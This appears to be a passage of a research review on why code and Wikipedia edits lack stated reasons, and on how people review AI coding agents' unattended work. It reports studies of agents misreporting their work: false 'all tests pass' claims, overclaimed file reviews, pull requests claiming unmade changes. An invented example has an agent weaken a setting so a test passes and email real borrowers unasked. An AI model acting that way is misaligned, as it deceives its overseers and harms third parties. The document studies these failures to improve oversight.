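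In most cases, only colleagues knew the reasons for a design. Some reasons were in emails, bug reports, notebooks or comments in the code, but developers rarely searched these because they expected them to be inaccurate or out of date. If the colleague who knew was away, the task often had to wait. One developer described long design meetings that ended in a consensus, but said that "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that".

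The sample was small, and many of the teams were busy fixing bugs. Ko and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers developers found were correct, so some successful searches may have ended with a wrong reason.

*How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?* (Tao, Dang and colleagues, 2012), another study at Microsoft, seems to have found the opposite. Of 1,279 people invited to take a survey, 180 replied. They rated 15 questions about a code change from 0 to 3, both for importance and for the difficulty of finding the answer. They rated the reason for the change as the most important item and also the easiest to find, with a difficulty of about 1, or "relatively easy".

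This surprised Tao and colleagues, who asked 23 people about it by email. Nineteen broadly agreed that reasons were easy to find, but 17 of them said this depended on an informative description of the change, and the other two said it depended on readable code. Three disagreed, because descriptions were often poor or missing. One had reviewed a change described only as "refactor code", which means reorganising code without altering what it does. The change did much more than that, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether it was meant to make the program faster, prepare for a new feature or settle "political divisions within the product team".

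The two studies are compatible if reasons are easy to find when somebody has written them down and hard to find otherwise. The situations also differed, since Ko's developers were often asking about existing code, while two-thirds of Tao's respondents said they often had to understand changes when reviewing a colleague's work, when they could presumably still ask the author. In an example from Tao and colleagues, a Mozilla reviewer could see exactly which line a programmer had added, but had to write back "Why this change here?" A survey also measures only how easy people think the question is, so somebody who confidently accepts a wrong reason would call it easy too.

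For *Software History under the Lens* (2015), Codoban, Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and surveyed 217 people recruited through sites such as Reddit and Twitter. To understand a commit, respondents most often read its message, followed by its diff. But 66% of them named uninformative messages as a problem, and 31% had trouble interpreting diffs. These percentages don't show how many messages are bad. The interviews suggested that the best way to learn the deeper reasons for a change was to ask its author or another colleague who knew the code.

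Respondents used changes from the past two weeks or so mainly to keep up with their colleagues, and older changes to recover requirements and reasons. So people often look for a reason after the author has had time to forget it or leave. One interviewee said that returning even to their own work after six months was difficult because they had lost the context.

### What commit messages and edit summaries contain

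Researchers generally agree that a good commit message explains what changed and why, as *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) notes. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) checked 1,597 messages from five popular open-source Java projects against this standard. On average, 56% of a project's messages met it, but the share ranged from 42% to 82%. Another 28% said only what had changed, 12% gave only the reason, and the rest, such as "Polish" and "Loader changes," gave neither.

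These figures include messages that don't state a reason in words. Tian and colleagues counted a link to an issue report, which describes a bug or requests a feature, as a reason. They also counted messages whose reason seemed obvious, such as "fix typo a->an". They looked more closely at 271 of the messages that met the standard and found that 19 gave the reason only as a link and about 49 gave none. If the others that met the standard were similar, only around 42% of all the messages stated a reason in words.

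It is sensible to leave out the reason for correcting a typing error. But Tian and colleagues also treated tidying and reorganising code as self-explanatory, and the Microsoft reviewer's trouble with "refactor code" suggests that such changes sometimes need explaining.

Commit messages are probably worse in most projects, since Tian and colleagues chose active ones where they expected good messages. They cite earlier work on more than 23,000 open-source projects, in which about 14% of messages were empty and only 10% contained normal descriptive sentences. A single reason may also not explain a whole commit. *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (Tao and Kim, 2015) found that up to 29% of the 453 changes it inspected mixed several purposes.

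When a commit message doesn't give the reason for a change, another document may. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) read the issue reports, pull requests and reviews connected to 63 commits from Tian's collection. The commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. One message was "Dropping ALPN support", which refers to a feature for choosing how two computers will communicate. Two issue reports explained that this change was needed because a fault in Android could make programs crash. One of them also recorded the alternatives that the developers had considered. No single kind of document reliably contained the goal, the need and the alternatives.

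*Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 500,000 edits to English Wikipedia articles in August 2023 had no edit summary. Two of the researchers each judged how good the summaries were in a sample of 100 edits from that month, and what a language model could work out from the diff alone.

| Judgement | Both researchers agreed | At least one thought so |
|---|---|---|
| The summary describes the change | 75% | 86% |
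| The summary explains the reason | 26% | 46% |
| The summary is too vague or misleading | 23% | 46% |
| A model could describe the change from the diff | 96% | 99% |
| A model could explain the reason from the diff | 8% | 28% |

Most of the misleading summaries were too vague, such as "updated", or mentioned only part of the edit, and few were dishonest. The partial ones are probably worse for a returning reader. A vague summary at least leaves her curious, but if an edit labelled "Fixed typo" also changes a figure, the label gives her a reason not to look at it.

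Experienced editors wrote fewer vague or misleading summaries than people without an account (12–32% against 40–64%), but they gave their reasons no more often (20–40% against 20–44%). These comparisons are rough because each group had only 25 edits. The wide ranges also show that two people often disagreed about whether a summary contained a reason.

### When readers agree about the purpose

In *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia* (2017), Yang, Halfaker and colleagues worked with Wikipedia editors to define 13 intentions behind edits, such as copy editing, simplification and vandalism. Four students then labelled 4,977 random edits after seeing the text before and after each one, and could give an edit several labels. Their overall consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.782 out of a maximum of 1. Researchers commonly accept anything above 0.7.

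Agreement depended heavily on the intention. It was 0.894 for vandalism and 0.800 for copy editing, but only 0.528 for simplification and 0.394 for clarification (explaining an existing fact without adding information). A rude word in a chemistry article is fairly clear evidence of vandalism, but to tell a clarification from an addition, a reader must decide whether the new words add information, which may require knowing the subject. Clarifications were also only 0.7% of edits, so the students had little practice with them.

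Several of the categories are closer to descriptions of a change than to reasons for it. For example, "Verification" covers adding or changing references, but an editor might add a reference because a reader questioned a claim or because she wrote the book it cites.

High agreement doesn't show that the students were right about the editors' purposes. They had the same training, guidelines and text, so if the text suggested the wrong purpose, they could all make the same mistake. Four people who read Carla's edit might all say that she wanted to save money, and all be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because if two readers give conflicting answers, at least one of them must be mistaken.

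The editors' own comments provide some independent evidence, though Yang and colleagues warn that these may be missing, inaccurate or limited to one of several intentions. The researchers trained programs to predict the labels. A program that used only the comments got the full set of labels right for 35% of edits. The figure was 39% for one that used everything except the comments, mainly features of the diff, and 43% for one that used both. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 28% of the time.

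This result does not show that the diff reveals an editor's intention better than her own comment does. The programs had to match labels that people had chosen by looking at the diff, which favours the diff. But Yang and colleagues had added about 2,200 edits to the collection by searching comments for words such as "neutral", which favours the comments.

Rajagopal, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *One Document, Many Revisions*, had three paid online workers label each of about 12,000 edits, choosing from seven categories. The workers saw the editor's comment along with the edit. All three chose different categories for 23% of the edits. Overall agreement was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a different measure from Yang's, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The workers spent about 30 seconds on each edit and earned six cents for it, so they may not have read the comments closely.

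Rajagopal and colleagues discarded the edits with no majority and trained a program that, for about 90% of the rest, chose the category that at least two of the three workers had picked. Neither of these labelling projects asked editors why they made a change, soon after they made it, and compared their answers with readers' guesses. That would be a better test of whether readers can recover reasons.

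### Writing the note from the diff

Because people often leave notes out, researchers have tried to generate them. Some early programs analysed the code and filled in templates, which described what had changed but not why. Others found a similar past change and reused its message. This could supply a reason, but one written for a different change. Later programs learned from large collections of diffs and messages, much as translation software learns from texts in two languages. More recent work, such as *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), gives a large language model a few examples and asks it to write the next message.

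Edisum, the program that Šakota and colleagues built for Wikipedia, shows how such a system works:

1. Compare the article before and after the edit, and keep only the text that changed, marked as old or new.
2. Give GPT-3.5 five examples of good summaries and have it write new ones for edits that have none.
3. Train a much smaller model on these summaries, on ones by human editors, or on a mixture, so that Wikipedia can run it on its own computers.
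4. Give the small model the diff of a new edit, so that it can suggest a summary to the editor.

When trained on the GPT-3.5 summaries, Edisum performed about as well as human editors, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed better. But this mostly tested how well the models described edits. Šakota and colleagues told the large models to explain only what an edit had done, because the reason for it was often too hard to infer. They also left out edits that restored an earlier version, partly because the reasons for these usually come from outside the text.

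The models sometimes supplied a reason anyway. For one edit, GPT-4 wrote "Removed unnecessary quotation marks around the name Claudia." The word "unnecessary" implies a reason, which is probably correct. But GPT-4 inferred that reason from the edit, and a reader who saw the summary in the page history would naturally take it for the editor's own explanation.

If two people make the same edit for different reasons, a program given only the diff can at best suggest the most likely reason. A better model will guess more accurately, and it may often be right because people make most edits for ordinary reasons. Given the rest of Carla's budget, it might even detect that the grant ends before the second conference. But it will tend to be wrong when the reason is unusual, and those are the reasons Ana is least likely to think of herself.

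*Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) describes a program that infers the "most plausible" intention behind a commit from the diff, then revises this first draft after linking the commit to issue reports.

Generated notes can also leave out part of the change. The average diff in the data for *ComBeautify* (2026) is more than 20,000 characters long, so ComBeautify has a language model summarise the main changes in plain language, then uses the summary to write the commit message. Both steps drop details, and either could omit something as small as the Canmore gate.

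### What a good score means

Researchers usually score a generated message by comparing it with the one a person wrote. Several of the standard measures count shared words or phrases. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest common subsequence of words, as diff programs do with lines.

Suppose Carla's note was "Fund one conference because the second is after the grant ends". A program writes "Fund one conference because the second is over the budget limit". Eight of the eleven words match in order, so it scores 0.73 out of 1, although it gives the wrong reason. Another program writes "Drop a trip planned for when our money has run out". It gives the right reason but shares no words with Carla's note, so it scores zero. Measures that compare meaning would score the second program more fairly, but they could still give the first one a high score because most of its sentence is right.

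The human message may also be a poor standard for judging generated ones. *CAMGen* (2026) examines why some generated messages scored badly. In one case, the human had written only "DROOLS-5431 DMN XStream and JDK11", and the generated messages lost marks for containing more information than that. In other cases, the model had the evidence it needed and still got the change wrong. The score alone doesn't distinguish a poor human message from a model error.

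### Adding the missing information

If the diff doesn't contain the reason for a change, the program can be given a source that does. In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information*, Ren, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash write commit messages with and without the text of the issue report behind the change. With the report, the messages scored 20% to 31% higher on four measures based on wording and 8.7% higher on one based on meaning. Human judges who read messages for 50 commits found those written with the report clearer, generally more complete, and no less correct.

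Some of that improvement may come from shared wording, since programmers often borrow words from the issue report when they write the commit message. Ren and colleagues removed the most obvious cases, where the first line of the message nearly repeated the report's title. When they also gave the models a similar earlier commit from the same project, BLEU, a score for wording, rose by another 29%, but the score for meaning rose by less than 3%. The earlier commit seems to have helped mainly with the project's style.

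The approach also needs an issue report. Ren and colleagues started with 249,830 commits and kept 47,664, partly because they required each commit to refer to exactly one issue report with usable text. For many of the excluded commits, a program would have to find the reason elsewhere or guess.

Argus, a tool built by Sun and colleagues, searches more widely. It picks out sentences about the goal, the need and the alternatives from the issue reports, pull requests and reviews connected to a commit, then summarises them. In a test on 50 commits, it found 93.2% of the sentences that the researchers had marked as relevant, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were among those. Twelve programmers who tried the summaries on unfamiliar changes said they were useful, but Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the summaries improved their understanding of the changes.

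Argus at least starts from what people wrote at the time, so a reader who doubts a reason it gives can check the original sentences. A reason inferred from the diff has no such source, and only the author can confirm it.

The best time to ask the author is probably when she saves the change, which is when Šakota and colleagues want Edisum to offer its suggestions. If a program suggests "Reduced travel to save money", Carla can replace that with the real reason in a few seconds. But if she is in a hurry and accepts the suggestion, Ana will find a plausible but wrong explanation under Carla's name.

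## What an agent leaves for the person who returns, 2025 and 2026

Carla can at least correct a suggested explanation before she saves her change. When an AI agent works through the night, it both makes the change and writes the explanation, and nobody sees either until morning. The person who comes back may find four records of the work.

| Record | What produces it | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
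| Recap | A language model, called by the surrounding software | The recent conversation |
| Written report or pull request description | The agent, usually at the end of the work | The agent's own view of the task and its results |
| Diff | A version control program such as Git | Two versions of the tracked files, meaning those the program follows |
| Action log | The software around the agent, at each tool call | The calls and their results |

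Language models write the recap and the report, so either can include "all tests pass" even if no test ran. The log contains a test run only if the agent started one. But the log is by far the longest of the four, so people have good reason to start with the others.

Background sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, commit their code changes before finishing but open a draft pull request only if the task calls for one, according to Anthropic. A user who then compares the agent's files with its latest commit will see no changes, because the commit already contains them. To see what the agent did, she has to compare the files with the point where its branch began. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a diff panel that offers this comparison and can also show the changes made in the current session or those not yet committed. None of the three views starts from the version she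 last read. The panel's list also leaves out test files and generated files until she clicks to see them.

### How software builds a recap

Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* announced a one-line recap for people who switch away from a Claude Code session and come back. The software prepares the recap in the background if the person is looking at another window and at least three minutes have passed since the agent finished its last turn (roughly one instruction and everything the agent does in response). The session must have had at least three turns, and the software never shows two recaps in a row. Recaps are limited to 400 characters and are on by default. People can also request one with a command.

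The three-turn rule seems to exclude someone who gives one long instruction and leaves. But Claude Code has a separate screen for background sessions, and Anthropic's *Agent view* says that opening a session there shows a short recap of what happened while the user was away. The screen also shows a one-line summary of each session, which a small, cheap model rewrites after each turn.

Qwen Code is a similar agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's *Session Recap Design* sets out how its recap works:

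1. The program notes the time when the terminal window loses focus.
2. When the person returns after five minutes or more, it checks that the agent is idle and that the person has sent at least two messages since the last recap. If the agent is still working, it waits.
3. It removes the tool calls, their results and the model's hidden reasoning from the conversation, then keeps the last 30 messages.
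4. It sends these to a language model, preferably a fast one, and asks for one or two sentences of under 40 words in all. The first should give the overall task, followed by the next step.
5. It displays the answer in dim type, so that nobody mistakes it for a reply from the agent. If the answer lacks the expected markers, it displays nothing.

The instructions forbid the model to list what the agent did. Qwen Code also removes the tool results, because a single one can run to more than 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and would crowd out the conversation. This is sensible for a recap meant to answer "where did I leave off?", but it can report a change only if somebody mentioned it in the conversation. The recap reminds people what they were doing, whereas the arrows in the ship experiment showed them only what had changed.

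GitHub's Chronicle covers several sessions at once. Its "standup" command, named after the short daily meetings in which programmers report their progress, uses the stored history of a person's sessions with the Copilot agent. According to GitHub, it looks at which branches the person worked on, what they accomplished and which pull requests they mentioned, and groups the items into finished and unfinished work. It also checks the current status of each pull request, so that part of the summary doesn't depend on what an agent wrote the day before.

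The report covers the last 24 hours unless the person asks for another period, so on a Monday morning the default would miss Friday's work. Chronicle was experimental in April 2026 and at first covered only terminal sessions. GitHub later extended it to agents running in the cloud and in code editors, according to *Gain insights across your agent sessions with /chronicle*. Chronicle still covers only the person's own sessions, so it won't show what a colleague's agent did to the same files.

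### An invented night's work

In this invented example, Dora maintains the software of a public library, where some borrowers have been getting every overdue reminder twice. At six one evening she asks an agent to find the cause, fix it and open a pull request, then goes home.

The agent reads about forty files and finds two scheduled jobs that send the same reminders. It tries to stop the jobs from running together, but this breaks another test, so it undoes the edit. It then adds a field for the date of each borrower's last reminder and makes both jobs skip anyone reminded within 24 hours. Its new test needs an overdue borrower, so the agent creates one by cutting the library's grace period from three days to one in a settings file. The tests pass. To check the fix, it runs the reminder program, which uses the library's real mail service and emails fourteen borrowers at 2:10 a.m.

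In the morning, the recap reads, "Fixing duplicate overdue reminders. The pull request is open; next step is to review and merge it." According to the pull request description, the jobs now record each borrower's last reminder and skip anyone reminded within a day. It also lists a new test, passing results for all tests, and a trial run that sent one email per borrower. The diff covers six files, and the action log has 160 entries.

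Dora can put Tam and Greenberg's six questions to these records.

| Question | Recap | Description | Diff | Action log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where? | – | The reminder jobs | Every changed line in six files | The files, and the mail service |
| Who? | – | The agent, as author of the pull request | Nobody, without the commit's author line | The agent, at every step |
| What? | The task only | The main change and the new test | All the edits, including the grace period | The edits, and the command that sent the emails |
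| How? | – | The final method | The net result | The steps, including the abandoned attempt |
| When? | – | When the pull request opened | – | The time of each step |
| Why? | The request | To stop duplicate reminders | – | Clues from the order of the steps |

Everything in the description is true, but it doesn't mention the change to the grace period, a single line in a settings file. If Dora merges the work, every borrower will get reminders two days early. The diff shows the line but gives no reason for it. In the log, the edit comes between a failed test and a successful one, so she can work out that the agent probably changed the setting to make the test pass.

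The description mentions a trial run, but not that the emails went to real people. She might well picture a test mailbox.

Claude Code has a feature for catching omissions of this kind, called "You should know", which Anthropic leaves off by default. While the agent works, a second copy of the model periodically rereads the conversation and looks for one thing the person may have missed, such as a trade-off the agent chose without mentioning it. The second copy could plausibly catch the grace period, since it sees the tool results as well as the messages. It can't open files or run anything, so it depends on what is already in the conversation.

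### Effects outside the tracked files

A diff of the library's code can't show the fourteen emails, because sending them changed no tracked file. The same applies when an agent restarts a server, deletes rows from a database, posts a comment or orders something. Rejecting the pull request usually doesn't undo these effects.

The log has an entry for the command, but it may look much like the 159 others. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode* says that the transcript collapses calls to connected services into a line such as "Called slack 3 times", which a reader has to expand. The collapsed line shows that the agent used a messaging service, but not what it wrote or to whom. Dora's agent would leave even less of a trace, because it started an ordinary program that then sent the emails. The log would contain the program's name and whatever the program printed.

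A log entry also doesn't prove that an action had the intended effect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but running the old version. In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged.

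*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents modify other agents, provides some further evidence of this problem. It checked the modified agents' claims against logs of their effects, the state of the system and the files they produced. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent, at least one claim contradicted these records. Other agents built these agents for a test, so the figure is weak evidence about commercial products.

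Software could pick out the most worrying entries. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of agent reports, found that only 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting a shared history. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to read them all. But a list of dangerous commands would not include the library's reminder program unless somebody had added it. St. John and Smallman's "trip wires" have the same weakness.

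### How much of the work reaches the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared three things an agent leaves behind: the plan it states before acting, the log of its tool calls, and its final message to the user. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions by developers who had agreed to record their work with coding agents. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. Not every session had all three records, so each result is based on fewer sessions than the full collection.

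Researchers matched each claim in the final messages of 5,115 sessions to at most one action in the session's log. Omission, the share of actions that no claim matched, averaged 90.6%, so the reports referred to about one action in eleven on average.

The median report matched only 5% of the actions in its session, mainly because reports are short and the rule matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, which could match at most four actions, or 7%. If an agent writes "updated the tests" after editing ten test files, the rule credits it with one edit.

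A summary should leave out routine actions. Dora doesn't need to hear about forty files the agent read, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a report mentioning everything would be as long as the log. By their measure, her pull request description omits at least 155 of 160 actions. Only two of these omissions would bother her, the edit to the grace period and the use of real addresses, but the measure gives them the same weight as leaving out a file the agent opened.

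In a second test, the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running a command. They told it not to add actions just because a competent agent would probably have taken them. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were real with the share of real actions that were listed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.20. Long logs and short reports also lower this score.

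When the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's lines, the report had omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more. A returning reader can therefore tell very little from an unusually thin report about whether the work needs correction.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report resembles the plan more than what the agent actually did. They reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of six types of action and compared them by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the same idea that Hunt and McIlroy used for files. They defined two measures:

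- Divergence is 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of the plan. It is 0 if the log contains every planned step in order, and 1 if it contains none.
- The repair index is LCS(report, plan) ÷ length of the report, minus LCS(report, log) ÷ length of the report. It is positive if the report fits the plan better than the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. The log shows two reads and an edit, but no tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so divergence is 1/3. The agent then reports that it edited the file and that the tests pass. Both claims match the plan, but only the first matches the log, so the repair index is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

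Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. The median repair index was exactly zero, so reports in general were no closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. Reports tended to be slightly closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, but were closer to the plan when agents had departed furthest from it.

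Some of this may come from how the measures are calculated. Both use the same log, so a log with few types of action will tend to match both the plan and the report badly. Controlling for the length of all three sequences barely changed the result, but length is not quite the same as variety. The measure is also coarse, with only six types of action and about four claims per report. It covers the order and type of steps, so a report with a high index could still describe the outcome correctly.

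If the drift is real, it is awkward for someone who read the plan before leaving. The report will match what she expected, most often when the work departed from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing which planned steps have a counterpart in the log, but they have not tested this.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims. When simple rules could not settle whether the log supported a claim, a language model judged it, and a person independently judged 99 of these claims. The model accepted 67% of the 99 and the person only 36%. This agreement was so poor that the researchers draw no conclusion from the resulting rate of unsupported claims. In one example they checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files. In another, it announced a new pull request although the log contained no command to create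 one.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) made the largest check of descriptions against code in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents in fairly popular open-source projects and found 406 (1.7%) whose descriptions clearly did not match the code.

A simple formula detected mismatches by scoring each pull request from 0 to 1 on three signals: whether the description was long enough for the amount of code changed (30% of the score), whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed (40%), and whether its wording suited the type of task (30%). Scores below 0.61 counted as a mismatch.

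Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to check the formula. About 74% of those it flagged were real mismatches, but it found only 55% of the mismatches in the sample. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of mismatched pull requests would be about 2.4%. It could be higher, since the sample was balanced across score levels and probably contained more obvious mismatches than usual.

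The formula also can't check individual claims. A description that says "fixes the login error" scores well if login files changed, even if the error remains. Dora's description would pass easily, because it is the right length and mentions the right kinds of file. So 1.7% is an estimate of glaring mismatches, and most misleading descriptions are probably subtler.

Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault, in 45.4% of them, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the extent of the change, and 18.8% contained only placeholder text. The agent may have planned some of the missing changes, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent opened a pull request with a plan and then failed, the description would list work it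 never did. This would also help to explain why projects accepted only 28% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80% of the others.

The rate varied from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. These figures are a poor guide to which agent to trust now. The study appeared in January 2026, so its pull requests come from 2025 at the latest, and all five products have since moved to newer models. The collection also had only 220 pull requests from Claude Code.

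Another study from the same month, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their diffs. This fits with the low rate of glaring mismatches, but as with generated commit messages, a description with a high similarity score can still contain false statements. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises the makers of agents to have them describe the whole change, including the reasons for it, instead of just stringing commit messages together.

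### Closer checks find more faults

Studies that check individual claims find far more problems. Yang and colleagues took reports from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used, and compared each claim with the earlier conversation and tool results. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

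That is more than twenty times Gong's figure, but the two measure different things. Yang and colleagues count a report if even one claim in it is overstated, and the reports cover tests, deployments and causes as well as code. They also warn that 37% describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection.

In a separate set of 339 faulty claims that users challenged and agents then admitted, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. The agent had usually done real work. In one case it replaced text boxes with drop-down lists in one form and reported that "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still used text boxes. Seeing real changes in the diff makes the rest of such a claim more believable than it should be.

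Some tasks produce no changes to check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including several from 2026 such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing collections of files, such as a payments program or a set of mathematical proofs. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

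When agents had skipped files, their final reports were misleading 80.4% of the time. In 52.8% of these runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates overstate how often it occurs in everyday work. But the study shows that newer models still misreport what they did. It also includes a case where only the log can show whether an agent read all the files or only half of them, since the diff is empty either way.

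### How this differs from a human colleague

People also write vague notes, overstate their progress and leave things out. One difference is that agents can do more work while the developer is away. The median SWE-chat session had 59 actions, so a developer who starts five sessions in an evening could return to about 300 actions, summarised in about 20 claims. A human colleague would probably have taken days to do that much, and the developer would have heard about some of it along the way.

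Agents may also pass on work they did not do themselves, because several products let an agent hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents without verifying them. In their experiments, requiring agents to use subagents increased the number of files read, but when reviews were still incomplete, the reports on them were no more honest.

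The other difference is that an agent's stated reason for an action is text the model generates, and a different process may have produced the action. When Ben said he had cut a paragraph to save space, he was hiding a quarrel with Carla, but he presumably knew about the quarrel. Smyth and colleagues cite studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which models' explanations of their answers left out what had influenced those answers. The studies covered single answers, so although they give good reason to doubt an agent's explanations of long runs, they don't show how often its reasons for its edits are wrong.

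The log may not help much, because it records the agent's actions but only occasionally its reasoning. Just 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions contained any of the model's reasoning, and the median passage was 40 characters long. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take these passages to be summaries of the reasoning.

Claude Code lets people ask side questions during a session, and according to Anthropic, the model answers them from what is already in the conversation. So if Dora asks why the grace period changed, the model will interpret much the same record that she could read herself. Its answer may save her an hour and may well be right, but it isn't a memory of the motive, as a colleague's answer could be. A confident tone doesn't make the answer any better supported.

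She can check some of the agent's reasons without knowing what went on inside the model. "The reminders went out twice because two jobs sent them" is a claim about the library's software, which she can test by switching off one job. Agents get such claims wrong too. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a program played no sound and an agent blamed a particular audio component, although nothing it had observed singled out that component. A reader can find such a mistake by running the program. If the agent says it chose one method over another because it was simpler, she can judge whether the method is simpler, but not whether that was why the agent chose it.

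## How well people review a run they did not watch, 2026

Dora could find the fourteen emails and the change to the grace period by reading all 160 entries in her agent's log. Few people have time for that, so researchers have designed other ways to show a run, meaning everything an agent does on one task. Several groups tested these displays in 2026. Some measured whether people could tell a right result from a wrong one. Others timed how long people took to find facts about a run, or asked them how well they thought they understood it. A display that does better on one of these measures doesn't always do better on the others.

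### Reading the list of steps

Reviewers usually see a list of the agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied the list in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent works in a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The list shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

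In the first study, people ran three tasks at once, so they kept leaving each one and coming back to it. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the twelve finished attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

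The other tasks went better. Five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site were wrong, and one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart was wrong. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, although the cart contained only two.

Most participants found the list long and repetitive. One said that after missing something as it happened, "it's hard for me to go back". Eight of the twelve wanted to leave the agent working while they did something else, which is when they would most need to go back.

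Some people also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw a result. One person noticed that one of the six recipes was missing and decided that five were good enough. A reviewer may therefore have a good reason to accept a result that a researcher counts as an error.

### Three summaries and a reasonable-looking process

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined that they had set some tasks earlier and were now returning to the answers. They had to decide whether each answer was correct.

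- The flowchart has a box for each main action and arrows for the order. Clicking on a box brings up the matching screenshot.
- The citation display is a short written justification of the answer, in which underlined phrases lead to screenshots.
- The specification has two lists. The requirements are conditions that a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent met. The assumptions are choices the agent made along the way that affect the answer, for example that a family buying museum passes won't bring guests.

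The researchers wrote all three by hand from the agent's own record. If the record wrongly showed a requirement as met, they ticked it anyway, as an automatic version might. The full list of steps was always available too.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
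| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification seems to have worked best, though it was also the slowest. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have done much the same.

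Checking the process in this way catches some mistakes. One question asked for hikes in Yellowstone that several people with children had recommended. A participant saw that the agent had no step for finding out whether the reviewers had children, and correctly rejected the answer. But an agent with a good plan can make a mistake at any step. Suppose it looks up an actor's television series, compares their ratings and checks where people can watch them. If it misreads one rating, its answer may be wrong, but the flowchart looks the same. The flowchart shows that the agent compared the ratings, and a reader can easily assume that it compared them correctly.

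Screenshots reassured people in a similar way. People could see evidence for each part of the answer, but only from pages the agent had chosen to visit. One participant objected that "we can only validate by the path they go through", when other websites might have conflicting information.

Leaving the process out didn't work well either. Some people found the specification disjointed, and they turned to the full list of steps eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. But they liked the assumptions, and one person ranked the specification first because it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find.

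### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The final interface combined the specification with the full list of steps. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant passage and screenshot and highlighted the important part. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it had not found the information, and a red cross meant the information contradicted the requirement.

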